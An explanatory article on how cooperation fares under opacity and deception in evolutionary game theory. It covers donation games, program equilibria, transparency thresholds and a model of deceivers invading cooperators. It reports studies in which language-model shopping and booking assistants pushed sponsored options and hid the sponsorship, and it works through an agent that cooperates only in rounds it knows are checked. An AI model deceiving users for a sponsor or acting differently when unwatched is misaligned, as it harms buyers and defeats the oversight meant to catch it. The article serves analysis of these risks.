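# Can cooperation survive opaque and deceptive agents? What evolutionary game theory shows

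## Hidden actions, deception and the games used to study them

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when the payoff of each behaviour depends on what everyone else does. One of its central problems is how cooperation survives. Helpers give something up, so those who accept help and give none should do better and replace them. Many explanations for why this does not always happen assume that players know something about each other, such as what a partner did last time. This raises the question of what happens to cooperation when agents can hide their actions, or pass for cooperators while exploiting their partners.

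*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) describes a customer who asks the automated sales agent on a shop's website for advice. The agent recommends product A from one company over product B from another, and the customer cannot tell why. Product A may be the better match, but it may also be more expensive, or the shop may have an arrangement with its maker. To find out, the customer would need the agent's source code, the specifications of the alternatives and knowledge of the shop's business relationships. As *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out, shopping sites charge sellers a referral fee that is a share of the price, so a site profits more when the buyer picks a more expensive version of the same thing.

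Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, put 23 language models in the sales agent's position. Each acted as a booking assistant and chose between two flights, one of which was sponsored and cost almost twice as much. The instructions encouraged the model to favour the sponsoring airlines but left the decision to it. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked for a particular unsponsored flight, and models that brought up a sponsored alternative often failed to disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. Newer models have replaced these, but Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, found much the same behaviour in ten open-weight models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a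 neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0%. The buyer's ignorance was easy to remedy in that setting, where the assistant had only two flights to compare and they differed mainly in price.

### The donation game

The simplest game with this structure is the donation game, which LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, treat as the basic model of reciprocity. Two players choose at the same time. To cooperate is to pay a cost c so that the other player gains a benefit b, with b greater than c. To defect is to withhold that help. Han and colleagues set b = 2 and c = 1, which gives the row player these payoffs:

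| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 |
| **Player defects** | b = 2 | 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both defect, they get nothing, whereas they would have earned 1 each by cooperating. This makes the donation game a special case of the prisoner's dilemma.

The sales agent cooperates by recommending the product that fits the preferences the buyer has revealed, and the cost is the extra income the shop forgoes. It defects by serving the shop or a sponsor at the buyer's expense, for instance by pushing a more expensive model or an unneeded warranty. Han and colleagues treat the buyer's continued use of the agent as cooperation, which saves the shop the expense of having staff answer questions. The buyer defects by refusing to use the agent and asking for a human adviser. The analogy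 is looser for buyers, who walk away more to protect themselves than to exploit the shop. The two sides also have different things at stake, so *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and the makers of AI systems as two separate populations, each with its own payoffs.

### Opacity and deception

A buyer can lack information in several ways that are easy to confuse. In one, called hidden action, the buyer cannot see what the agent did, or can see it only at a cost. The action can stay hidden even when the buyer reads every word of the exchange. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that steers a buyer only by choosing which questions to ask. It asks about an attribute on which the favoured product excels, the buyer answers truthfully, and the recommendation follows faithfully from the answer. Although neither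 has said anything false, the buyer may still end up with a worse product, because the assistant never asked about the attribute that mattered more.

When an agent's disposition is hidden, rather than its actions, the buyer may know exactly what the agent did and still not know the rule behind it. An assistant that recommends the cheap flight today may always act in its user's interest, or may do so only for users who seem unable to afford the expensive one. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to 74% of users whose details suggested a privileged background and to 27% of those who seemed disadvantaged. A disadvantaged user with a complete record of their own bookings would have learned little about how the assistant treated other people.

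From here on, opacity covers both hidden actions and hidden dispositions, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Deception also requires a false signal, in which an agent poses as something it is not, usually a defector posing as a cooperator.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes close to separating the two. Across two studies, 2,012 people each chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Among people who used a search engine that ranked the sponsored titles higher, 22.4% chose one, little more than chance. When a chatbot had instructions to promote those titles, 61.2% did. Only 22.3% of the chatbot's users reported any bias, even though it had no instructions to hide what it was doing. When the researchers also told the chatbot to conceal its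 intent, participants' accuracy at naming the promoted books, counting those who saw no bias as zero, fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. The share who chose a sponsored book also fell by a third, to 40.7%. Models of disguised defectors subtract such a loss, d, from the deceiver's payoff.

These problems need different remedies. A buyer can deal with a hidden action by inspecting the transaction. To deal with a hidden disposition, the buyer needs evidence from other occasions or other customers. To deal with a false signal, the buyer needs evidence that a defector cannot easily produce.

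"Does cooperation survive?" also has several meanings, and different models address different ones. Cooperation may survive *despite* opacity, meaning that helping remains common among players who can observe little about each other. The much stronger claim that cooperation survives *because of* opacity requires comparing the same population with and without concealment and finding more cooperation with it. Deceivers may also persist alongside cooperators, either in steady proportions or in cycles. If a population settles at 60% cooperators and 40% deceivers, cooperation has survived opacity, but those proportions alone don't show whether opacity helped, and the cooperators continue to support the deceivers who exploit them.

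### Repeated play

Defection always yields a higher payoff than cooperation in a single round of the donation game, so cooperation depends on something beyond that round. The most familiar example is repetition, where the same two players meet again after each round with probability w. They play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or 50 when w = 0.98, and a player can decide whether to help based on what its partner did before.

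Tit-for-tat is the classic example of a conditional cooperator, a player who cooperates only with those it takes to be cooperators. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous one. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 50 each, while a player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Other conditional cooperators include generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, and the grim strategy, which never does. Opacity matters to the theory because all three strategies need to know what the partner did.

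### How strategies spread

Evolutionary models assume that successful strategies become more common, because successful individuals leave more offspring or because others copy them. Players are not assumed to work out the best strategy.

The standard tool for very large populations is the replicator dynamics. If a share x of the population uses a strategy that earns f, and the population average is f̄, the share changes at the rate x(f − f̄). Strategies that earn more than the average grow and those that earn less shrink. In the one-round donation game a cooperator always earns c less than a defector, so the share x of cooperators changes at the rate −c·x(1 − x) and falls toward zero. If the game instead lasts 50 rounds and a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat while the rest always defect, a tit-for-tat player earns 51x − 1 on average and a defector 2x. Tit-for-tat therefore grows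 when x exceeds 1/49, or about 2%, and shrinks below that. A population made up entirely of either strategy is stable against the other, because it returns to its original state after a sufficiently small share of the other enters. Bashir and colleagues use one such set of equations for users and another for makers, so each side's success depends on the current mix of strategies on the other side.

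Real populations are finite, and chance matters in them. Researchers often model this with the Fermi rule, under which a player with payoff f_A copies the strategy of a randomly chosen player with payoff f_B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))). Here β measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At β = 0.1, the value Han and colleagues use, a player has about a 52.5% chance of copying someone who earns 1 more and about a 47.5% chance of copying someone who earns 1 less. Bad strategies can therefore spread by luck, though good ones have an advantage that adds up over many imitations.

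Imitation never introduces new strategies, so one strategy eventually takes over the whole population. The fixation probability is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy does so. In a population of 100, a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage has a 1% chance. In the one-round donation game with β = 0.1, a lone defector has about a 9.7% chance of taking over a population of cooperators, while a lone cooperator among defectors has a chance of about four in a million.

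Suppose that players very rarely switch to a random strategy. The population then spends nearly all its time with everyone using the same strategy, until a new one takes over. The fixation probabilities determine the share of time spent in each of these uniform states, which is the usual measure of a strategy's success in finite-population models. In the one-round game, the population consists entirely of cooperators about 0.004% of the time. When players choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection over 50 rounds, and watching the partner doesn't lower their payoff, the population consists entirely of tit-for-tat players about 99% of the time.

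That 99% depends on which strategies the modeller allows. When players who always cooperate are included, the figure for tit-for-tat drops to about 67%, with about 27% for constant defectors and 6% for unconditional cooperators. An unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players earns as much as everyone else, so its strategy can take over by chance. Defectors can then spread because the population no longer retaliates. Cycles of this kind are common. In a game where people can contribute to a shared pot, take from it without contributing, or stay out, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) finds that a population with rare mutation and strong selection spends half its time with everybody staying out, a quarter with everybody contributing, and a quarter with everybody taking without contributing, whatever the game's other parameters.

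The method works only if random switches are rare. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) gives a threshold of 1/(N ln N) for a single population of N players, which is about 0.2% for N = 100. Above it, several strategies are usually present at once and researchers have to simulate the population directly. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the method to games between different populations, such as buyers and sellers, using a theorem by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof. Models of populations that mix people and machines usually also assume that the artificial agents are independent individuals, but a single company may own many of them and coordinate what they do, as Han, Leibo and colleagues point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

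### How much detection does cooperation need?

We can use these pieces to work out how much a partner has to see. Suppose a buyer and an assistant have been cooperating, so that each earns b − c per round. If the buyer notices a defection, which happens with probability m, cooperation ends for good. Otherwise, the defection has no consequences.

By defecting once, the assistant saves c. With probability m it then loses everything that future cooperation would have brought. The next round happens with probability w, the one after that with probability w², and so on, so the future is worth (b − c)(w + w² + …), which equals w(b − c)/(1 − w). Cooperating pays when the saving is no larger than the expected loss:

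c ≤ m · w(b − c)/(1 − w)

With b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.98, the future is worth 49, so an assistant does at least as well by staying honest if m, its chance of being caught each time it cheats, is at least 1/49, or about 2%. The same threshold applies to an assistant that cheats in every round. At m = 1/49, it can expect 25 rounds before the relationship ends or the buyer catches it, and it earns 2 per round, for a total of 50. An honest assistant also expects to earn 50, from 50 rounds at 1 each.

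This result is encouraging for anyone worried about opacity, but it depends heavily on a long and valuable relationship. With 10 rounds on average, the necessary detection rate is 11%. With two rounds it is 100%, and with fewer than two no amount of detection is enough. The margin matters just as much. With 50 rounds but b at only 1.1, m has to reach about 20%. A shop that earns little from a customer's loyalty and a lot from each expensive sale is in that position.

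The formula also leaves out most of what makes opacity difficult, including the checking cost ε of each look. With that cost, a buyer whose assistant always cooperates would do better to stop looking. Then m falls to zero and the assistant no longer gains by being honest. Han and colleagues set ε at 0.25 per round, a quarter of what mutual cooperation yields, and study trust-based strategies, which check less often once a partner has behaved well.

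The formula also assumes that checks are always accurate. If the buyer wrongly sees a defection in 2% of honest rounds, the relationship lasts about half as long even if the assistant never cheats. The assistant then has less to lose by cheating, so the necessary rate of checking, m, rises from about 2% to about 6%. The buyer can also miss real defections, sometimes because the assistant disguises them. A disguise that fools the buyer nine times out of ten raises the necessary m tenfold, to about 20%.

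Finally, the assistant in the formula cannot tell when the buyer is watching. It faces the same m in every round, so a small m can deter it from defecting in any of them. If it can recognise the rounds in which nobody looks, m is zero in those rounds and it gains c by defecting in each of them, however often the buyer looks at other times.

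## The view that cooperation needs transparent agents

In a repeated game, an agent that cheats risks losing its partner's future cooperation. When two players meet only once, neither can punish the other for cheating afterward. Cooperating can then be the better choice for a player only if its partner knows something about it before choosing, and responds to that knowledge. The view that cooperation needs transparent agents rests on this argument. The strongest form of this view comes from a branch of game theory in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code.

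### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) proposes a game in which two people each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once on their behalf. Each program receives the other's source code, then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither person can earn more by changing only their own program.

One program that supports cooperation compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. Later writers call it CliqueBot, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to work from the 1980s.

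Suppose both authors submit CliqueBot in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The programs cooperate and each author earns 1. If one author switches to a different program, the two texts no longer match, so the opposing CliqueBot defects and the author who switched earns at most 0. This removes the temptation to defect that exists in the ordinary game, where a player can earn 2 by defecting because the partner's action does not change. CliqueBot also cannot be exploited by any program, because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which cooperates too.

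Tennenholtz also proved more generally that players can reach any outcome in a program equilibrium as long as each gets at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. In the donation game that amount is 0, since a hostile opponent defects. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine how the players share the gains, and some of these outcomes are very unequal. For example, both players could submit the same program, under which the first player always cooperates, the second cooperates half the time, and each defects if the other submits a different program. The first player then expects 2 × ½ − 1 = 0 and the second expects 2 − ½ = 1.5, yet neither can gain by submitting something else.

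CliqueBot's main weakness is brittleness. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that two versions of CliqueBot will defect against each other even if they differ only in how their code is written. A population whose members all follow the same rule could therefore split into groups that never cooperate with one another.

### Cooperation on proof

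Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a mathematical proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. They call a program *unexploitable* if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate.

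Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection seems just as consistent as mutual cooperation, but Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules out mutual defection. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The proof system can derive this implication from the two programs' code. It can therefore prove P, and both FairBots cooperate. The argument doesn't work for mutual defection because FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation. It doesn't require identical code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

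The original FairBot can search for proofs indefinitely. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters. This program, DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), is still unexploitable, and two copies cooperate with each other if k is large enough.

They also studied its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Löb's theorem leads two CupodBots with a large k to defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems the more generous of the two programs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled an open problem with a computer-checked proof that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Even when programs can read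 everything about each other, the outcome depends on what they do when they fail to find a proof.

Another shortcoming of FairBot is that it cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could earn more by defecting. Unconditional cooperators can therefore drift into a population of FairBots and let defectors spread, as they can with tit-for-tat. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. With b = 2 and c = 1, an unconditional cooperator among PrudentBots earns −1 per game while the PrudentBots earn 1 from each other, so it cannot spread.

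Programs can also cooperate without proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the 5% chance ends the chain after about 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. A program that always defects still meets cooperation 5% of the time, so it earns 0.1 per game on average, compared with 1 for a cooperator. The simulating program must be able to run its opponent but doesn't need to analyze its code.

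### Partial transparency

Players usually know much less about each other than this. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, considered a one-shot donation game in which a player intends to cooperate but is thinking of defecting. The player believes that the partner would notice the switch in time with probability m, and would then defect too. If the partner otherwise cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns yb − c on average and switching earns (1 − m)yb. Cooperating is therefore better when

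m · y · b > c

With b = 2, c = 1 and a partner who is otherwise certain to cooperate, the detection rate m has to be above 50%. In a relationship that lasted 50 rounds on average, a rate of about 2% was enough. One-shot cooperation needs a much clearer view of the partner, before the partner has acted. Capraro and Halpern wanted to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, so m is the rate the player believes in, even if nobody can in fact notice anything.

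Duclaux and colleagues extended program games to partial transparency. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but the belief need not identify it. For instance, it might reveal only which company the opponent comes from. If the belief always identifies the opponent with certainty, the result is Tennenholtz's game. If the belief is the same for every opponent, a program can't respond differently to different opponents, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

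Between these extremes, information can support cooperation only if it reveals something about how the opponent will act. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise with the idea of an *undetectable deviation*, a change in what a program does that leaves its partner's belief unchanged. Write τ(π) for the belief that the partner's program receives when a player submits program π. The player *has undetectable deviations* if, for every program π, every belief μ that the player's own program might receive, and every action x, there is a program ρ such that

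τ(ρ) = τ(π), and ρ plays x when it receives μ.

Whatever program the player uses, some other program looks identical to the partner and takes whichever action the player prefers.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own action, and "pure" means nobody chooses at random. The prisoner's dilemma has only one pure Nash equilibrium, which is mutual defection.

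To see why, suppose there were a program equilibrium in which player 1 submits π₁, player 2 submits π₂, and both programs cooperate. Player 1's program receives some belief μ about π₂. By assumption, there is a program ρ that defects when it receives μ and for which τ(ρ) = τ(π₁). If player 1 submits ρ instead, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so player 1 earns b instead of b − c. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out every outcome in which either player could have done better against the other's action. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching programs when the other's program always defects.

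In the donation game, one opaque player is enough to end cooperation, however transparent the other is. Suppose a shop's sales agent can read the buyer's program in full, but the buyer cannot detect when the agent deviates. The agent must defect in any pure equilibrium, because otherwise it could switch to defection unnoticed and save c. The buyer would lose c by cooperating with a defecting agent, so it does better to defect too.

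The assumption is strong, though, because it requires every group of programs that look alike to the partner to contain both cooperators and defectors. For example, knowing which company made a program is useless if the company makes both kinds. If some recognisable group contained only programs that reciprocate, the assumption would fail and the theorem would no longer rule out cooperation. Research on the evolution of observable preferences similarly depends on whether defectors can imitate the marks of a cooperator.

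### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues used simulations to study what happens between full transparency and none. They set b = 3 and c = 1 and chose eight programs:

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what its opponent would do against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its opponent would do against DefectBot |
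| OBot | Cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | Cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate |
| CupodBot | Defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect |

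Under full transparency, 1,000 populations each started with a random mixture of the eight programs, whose shares then changed according to the replicator dynamics. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

DupocBot does well partly because it loses nothing to defectors. In the 50-round game, tit-for-tat had to make up about 2% of the population before it could grow, because it loses points by cooperating with each defector in the first round. In a population of DupocBots and DefectBots, DupocBot scores 0 against DefectBot and 2 against its own kind, so it grows from any starting share, though very slowly at first.

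To model partial transparency, the researchers gave each program a belief about its opponent that put the most weight on the opponent's actual program and less on programs that differed more from it. The *behavioural* measure of difference counts how many of the eight opponents two programs treat differently, and the *syntactic* measure compares the structure of their code.

The transparency level t is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average. It runs from 0, where the information reveals nothing about the opponent, to 1, where it identifies the opponent. Eight equally likely programs give 3 bits of uncertainty. At t = 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, roughly the uncertainty among three equally likely programs.

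Each program also had a caution level, which is how much of its belief has to fall on opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, DupocBot cooperates if at least 80% of the weight is on programs that it can prove would cooperate with it. The researchers varied t in steps of 0.01 and found the lowest value at which full cooperation was an equilibrium for each of six caution levels:

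| Caution level | Threshold, behavioural measure | Threshold, syntactic measure | Where populations cycled (behavioural measure only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | – |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 | – |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 | t = 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 | t = 0.13 to 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 | t = 0.34 to 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With the behavioural measure and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47. One step higher, at 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. The same change occurs at every caution level and with both measures, with all populations reaching full cooperation at or above the threshold and none below it.

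Below the threshold, populations nearly always end in mutual defection. The exceptions are the three narrow ranges in the last column, where the shares of CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot rise and fall in cycles without settling. Averaged over time, both players cooperate in about a fifth of games in these ranges.

These results support the view that transparency promotes cooperation, but the thresholds reflect the programs' caution as much as how much information cooperation needs. For any t above zero, the opponent's actual program has the highest probability. A program that acted on the most likely candidate would therefore behave as it does under full transparency, but none of the eight does this. They wait until enough probability has built up and then switch all at once, which explains the sudden jump. This also explains why a caution level of 1 requires full transparency,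 since at any lower t some probability remains on DefectBot. The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't explain the defection below the thresholds, because no two of these eight programs look exactly alike once t is above zero.

Whether there is a single threshold also depends on an unsolved problem in logic. DBot and EBot both simulate how their opponent would treat DefectBot, so to prove that either of them will cooperate, DupocBot has to prove, within its length limit, that its own search for a proof would fail against DefectBot. The results above assume that it can't. If it can, about 96% of populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency, but at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency, with none in between.

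### Defection among transparent agents

Transparency does not guarantee cooperation. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency, including t = 1, because an opponent that can read the code of a program that always defects still cannot change what that program does. Populations in the main simulations moved away from this equilibrium, but that depended on which programs were available. When Duclaux and colleagues added one program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot and another that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. Most of the rest were still defecting when the simulation ended.

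Experiments with language models that write their own programs had similar results. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs that could read each other's code. They told some copies to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to deceive when it helped, and some just to maximise their payoff. They then put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of either the non-deceiving or the deceptive type was stable. In a game about collecting coins, the agents told just to maximise their payoff displaced both other types. The deceptive agents gained only moderately from the non-deceiving ones, perhaps because the code was readable.

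### Cooperation among opaque agents

A more serious objection is that the case for transparency rests on one-shot games. When players meet repeatedly, they can respond to their partners' past actions without knowing how those partners work. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents came to rely on past actions even though they could read each other's code. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round of submissions and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and ended up close to tit-for-tat.

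This objection has very general theoretical support. According to the "folk theorems" of game theory, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. Tennenholtz obtained much the same set of outcomes for a single round with readable programs. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) note in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that such theorems hold in almost all models of repeated games, even when players receive only noisy or private signals of each other's actions. Cooperation therefore doesn't in general require transparent agents, because observable conduct can take the place of readable code.

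But the conduct does have to be observable. Pai and colleagues proved that if one player's change of action barely alters the probability of any signal, then for a given level of patience, players in every equilibrium of the repeated game do roughly what they would do in a single round. Repetition does little to deter defection that is so hard to detect. Defection tends to be this hard to detect in large groups where people see only a noisy total, such as the sum of everyone's contributions.

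Private signals cause a different problem. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) considers strategies that remain in equilibrium for all sufficiently patient players, so they don't depend on an exact level of patience. If players receive private signals with independent errors, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is constant defection. Roughly, a player who expects the partner to cooperate will attribute a bad signal to error. Punishing the partner would then only disrupt cooperation, so nobody punishes, and without punishment nobody has a reason to cooperate. More finely tuned strategies can avoid this result.

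Defenders of transparency can also reply that an agent's good conduct when watched is weak evidence of how it behaves unwatched. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of an observer who sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs. The program can do anything on all other inputs without the observer noticing. Testing deters misconduct only if the program can't distinguish test inputs from real ones.

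Suppose a buyer and a sales agent interact for 50 rounds with b = 2 and c = 1, and the agent knows which ten rounds the buyer will check. The agent cooperates in those ten and defects in the other 40. If the buyer sees only cooperation and so keeps cooperating, the agent earns 10 + 80 = 90, compared with 50 if it had cooperated in every round. The buyer ends up with 10 − 40 = −30, and more unchecked rounds would increase its loss.

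In principle, readable code avoids this problem because it specifies what the agent will do on every occasion, provided the code the partner reads is the code that runs. In practice, it may be impossible to read the code well enough. Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot's search for proofs computationally impractical, and they worked out what the program would do by proving theorems about it, without running the search. Simulating an opponent is easier, but it works only if the opponent can't tell a simulation from a real game, so it has the same weakness as testing.

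The defenders' reply therefore applies to agents that can recognise when someone is watching. If an agent defects in 40 of the 50 rounds and cannot tell which ten the buyer has randomly chosen to watch, the buyer will almost certainly see at least one defection. The buyer can then respond without reading the agent's code.

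## The view that deception spreads among cooperators and ends cooperation

The better conditional cooperators are at telling defectors from cooperators, the more a defector gains by passing for a cooperator. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, the biologists McNally and Jackson (2013) modelled this incentive and found that it can destroy cooperation completely.

### Three kinds of player

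Their model is a repeated donation game in a very large, well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Each player is a conditional cooperator, an open defector or a deceiver.

Conditional cooperators always help each other. They also help open defectors at a rate s, because they have to act before they know enough about a partner or because they make mistakes. For example, a tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector for five rounds helps only in the first, so s = 0.2.

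Deceivers never help, and hiding this lowers each one's payoff by d per round. The disguise works with probability q. When it fails, cooperators treat the deceiver like an open defector and help at the rate s. Cooperators therefore help deceivers at the rate q + (1 − q)s.

If x_C, x_X and x_D are the population shares of cooperators, deceivers and open defectors, the average payoffs per round are:

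- Cooperator: (b − c)x_C − c(q + s − qs)x_X − cs·x_D
- Deceiver: b(q + s − qs)x_C − d
- Open defector: bs·x_C

Only cooperators help others, so both kinds of defector depend on them for any benefit. Deceivers get more help than open defectors, but they lose d even when they meet someone who would never have helped them.

### When deceivers take over

Suppose nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator and a few deceivers arrive. A cooperator earns b − c and a deceiver earns b(q + s − qs) − d, so deceivers spread if

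b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c

The same condition is equivalent to c − d > b(1 − q)(1 − s). The left side is what a deceiver saves by disguising itself instead of helping. The right side is the help it loses when cooperators see through the disguise and refuse.

McNally and Jackson use b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2. A cooperator among cooperators earns 1, while an open defector earns 0.3 and cannot spread. If q = 0.8, cooperators help deceivers 84% of the time, so a deceiver earns 1.26 − d and invades whenever d is below 0.26.

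The deceivers' success doesn't last. At d = 0.1, for example, they earn more than open defectors only while cooperators make up more than about 10% of the population. Once everyone is a deceiver, nobody helps and everyone earns −0.1. An open defector earns 0 there because it has no disguise to maintain, so open defectors replace the deceivers.

Cooperators cannot easily come back. A lone cooperator among open defectors earns −0.1, because it sometimes helps them by mistake. Cooperators would have to exceed 12.5% of a population otherwise made up of open defectors before their share could grow. By then deception has disappeared too, so an observer would see only open defection and no sign of its cause.

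*Information-theoretic models of deception* simulates "fake news" in populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In these simulations too, even a very small group of deceivers that appeared only briefly could shift the population from cooperative to exploitative strategies. Whether the deceivers survived depended heavily on the cost of deception.

However, cooperation collapses only if the disguise works often enough. At q = 0.5, cooperators help deceivers 60% of the time, and a deceiver among cooperators earns 0.9 − d. This is less than the 1 that a cooperator earns, even if the disguise is free, so deceivers cannot invade. With these values of b, c and s, a free disguise has to work more than 58% of the time for deceivers to invade, and one that costs 0.1 has to work more than two-thirds of the time.

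### If disguise works less well as it spreads

In the collapse, q stays at 0.8 even when almost everyone is a deceiver. McNally and Jackson thought it more likely that cooperators would learn to recognise deception as they met more of it, so they also studied q = 1 − x_X, in which a disguise almost always fools cooperators when deceivers are rare and almost never when they are common.

A rare deceiver can now always invade a population of cooperators if d is less than c. But its advantage shrinks as others copy it, and the two types can settle into a stable mixture.

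At d = 0.1, this happens when half the population deceives. Disguises then work half the time and cooperators help deceivers 60% of the time. The payoffs are equal:

- Cooperator: 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35
- Deceiver: 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35

An open defector would earn only 0.15, so it cannot invade. The share of deceivers moves back toward one half, because deceivers earn less than cooperators above that share and more below it.

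Cooperation survives here in the sense that helpers remain common and nothing in the model displaces them. But the average payoff is 0.35, compared with 1 in a population of cooperators and 0 in one of open defectors. Players help in 40% of their decisions, and three-eighths of that help goes to deceivers. Most of the lost payoff comes from players not helping, and the disguises account for only 0.05 of it.

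The cost of disguise determines how much survives. Solving the same equations for other values of d gives:

| Cost of disguise, d | Cooperators | Deceivers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | no stable mixture | – | 0 after open defectors take over |
| 0.06 | 36% | 64% | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 68% | 32% | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 81% | 19% | 0.73 |

Below d = 0.05 the mixture disappears. Deceivers replace the cooperators even though their disguises work less and less well, and open defectors then replace the deceivers. Learning to spot deception therefore doesn't protect cooperation when d is this low. A population of open defectors remains stable at every value of d in the table, so the mixture can form only where cooperation was already established.

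Whether deception ends cooperation in this model depends on whether q falls as deceivers spread. McNally and Jackson assume that it does, and that cooperators get better at detection without losing any payoff. In practice, somebody may have to give up some payoff to detect deceivers, like the investigators who hunt them in *The evolution of deception*.

Deceivers can also learn. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents revised their own strategies over successive generations. When the rules allowed deception, a Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and its deception became more frequent and more intense. In one setting with no instructions about deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% and its deception density score rose from 0.64 to 0.78. These results show that practice can make deception more successful. They don't show what happens to q in a population, because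 a win rate measures the deceiver's success, not how many cooperators remain.

### Evidence from primates

McNally and Jackson looked for evidence in other primates that cooperators and deceivers can coexist. If they can, species that cooperate in more ways should offer deceivers more opportunities and show more deception.

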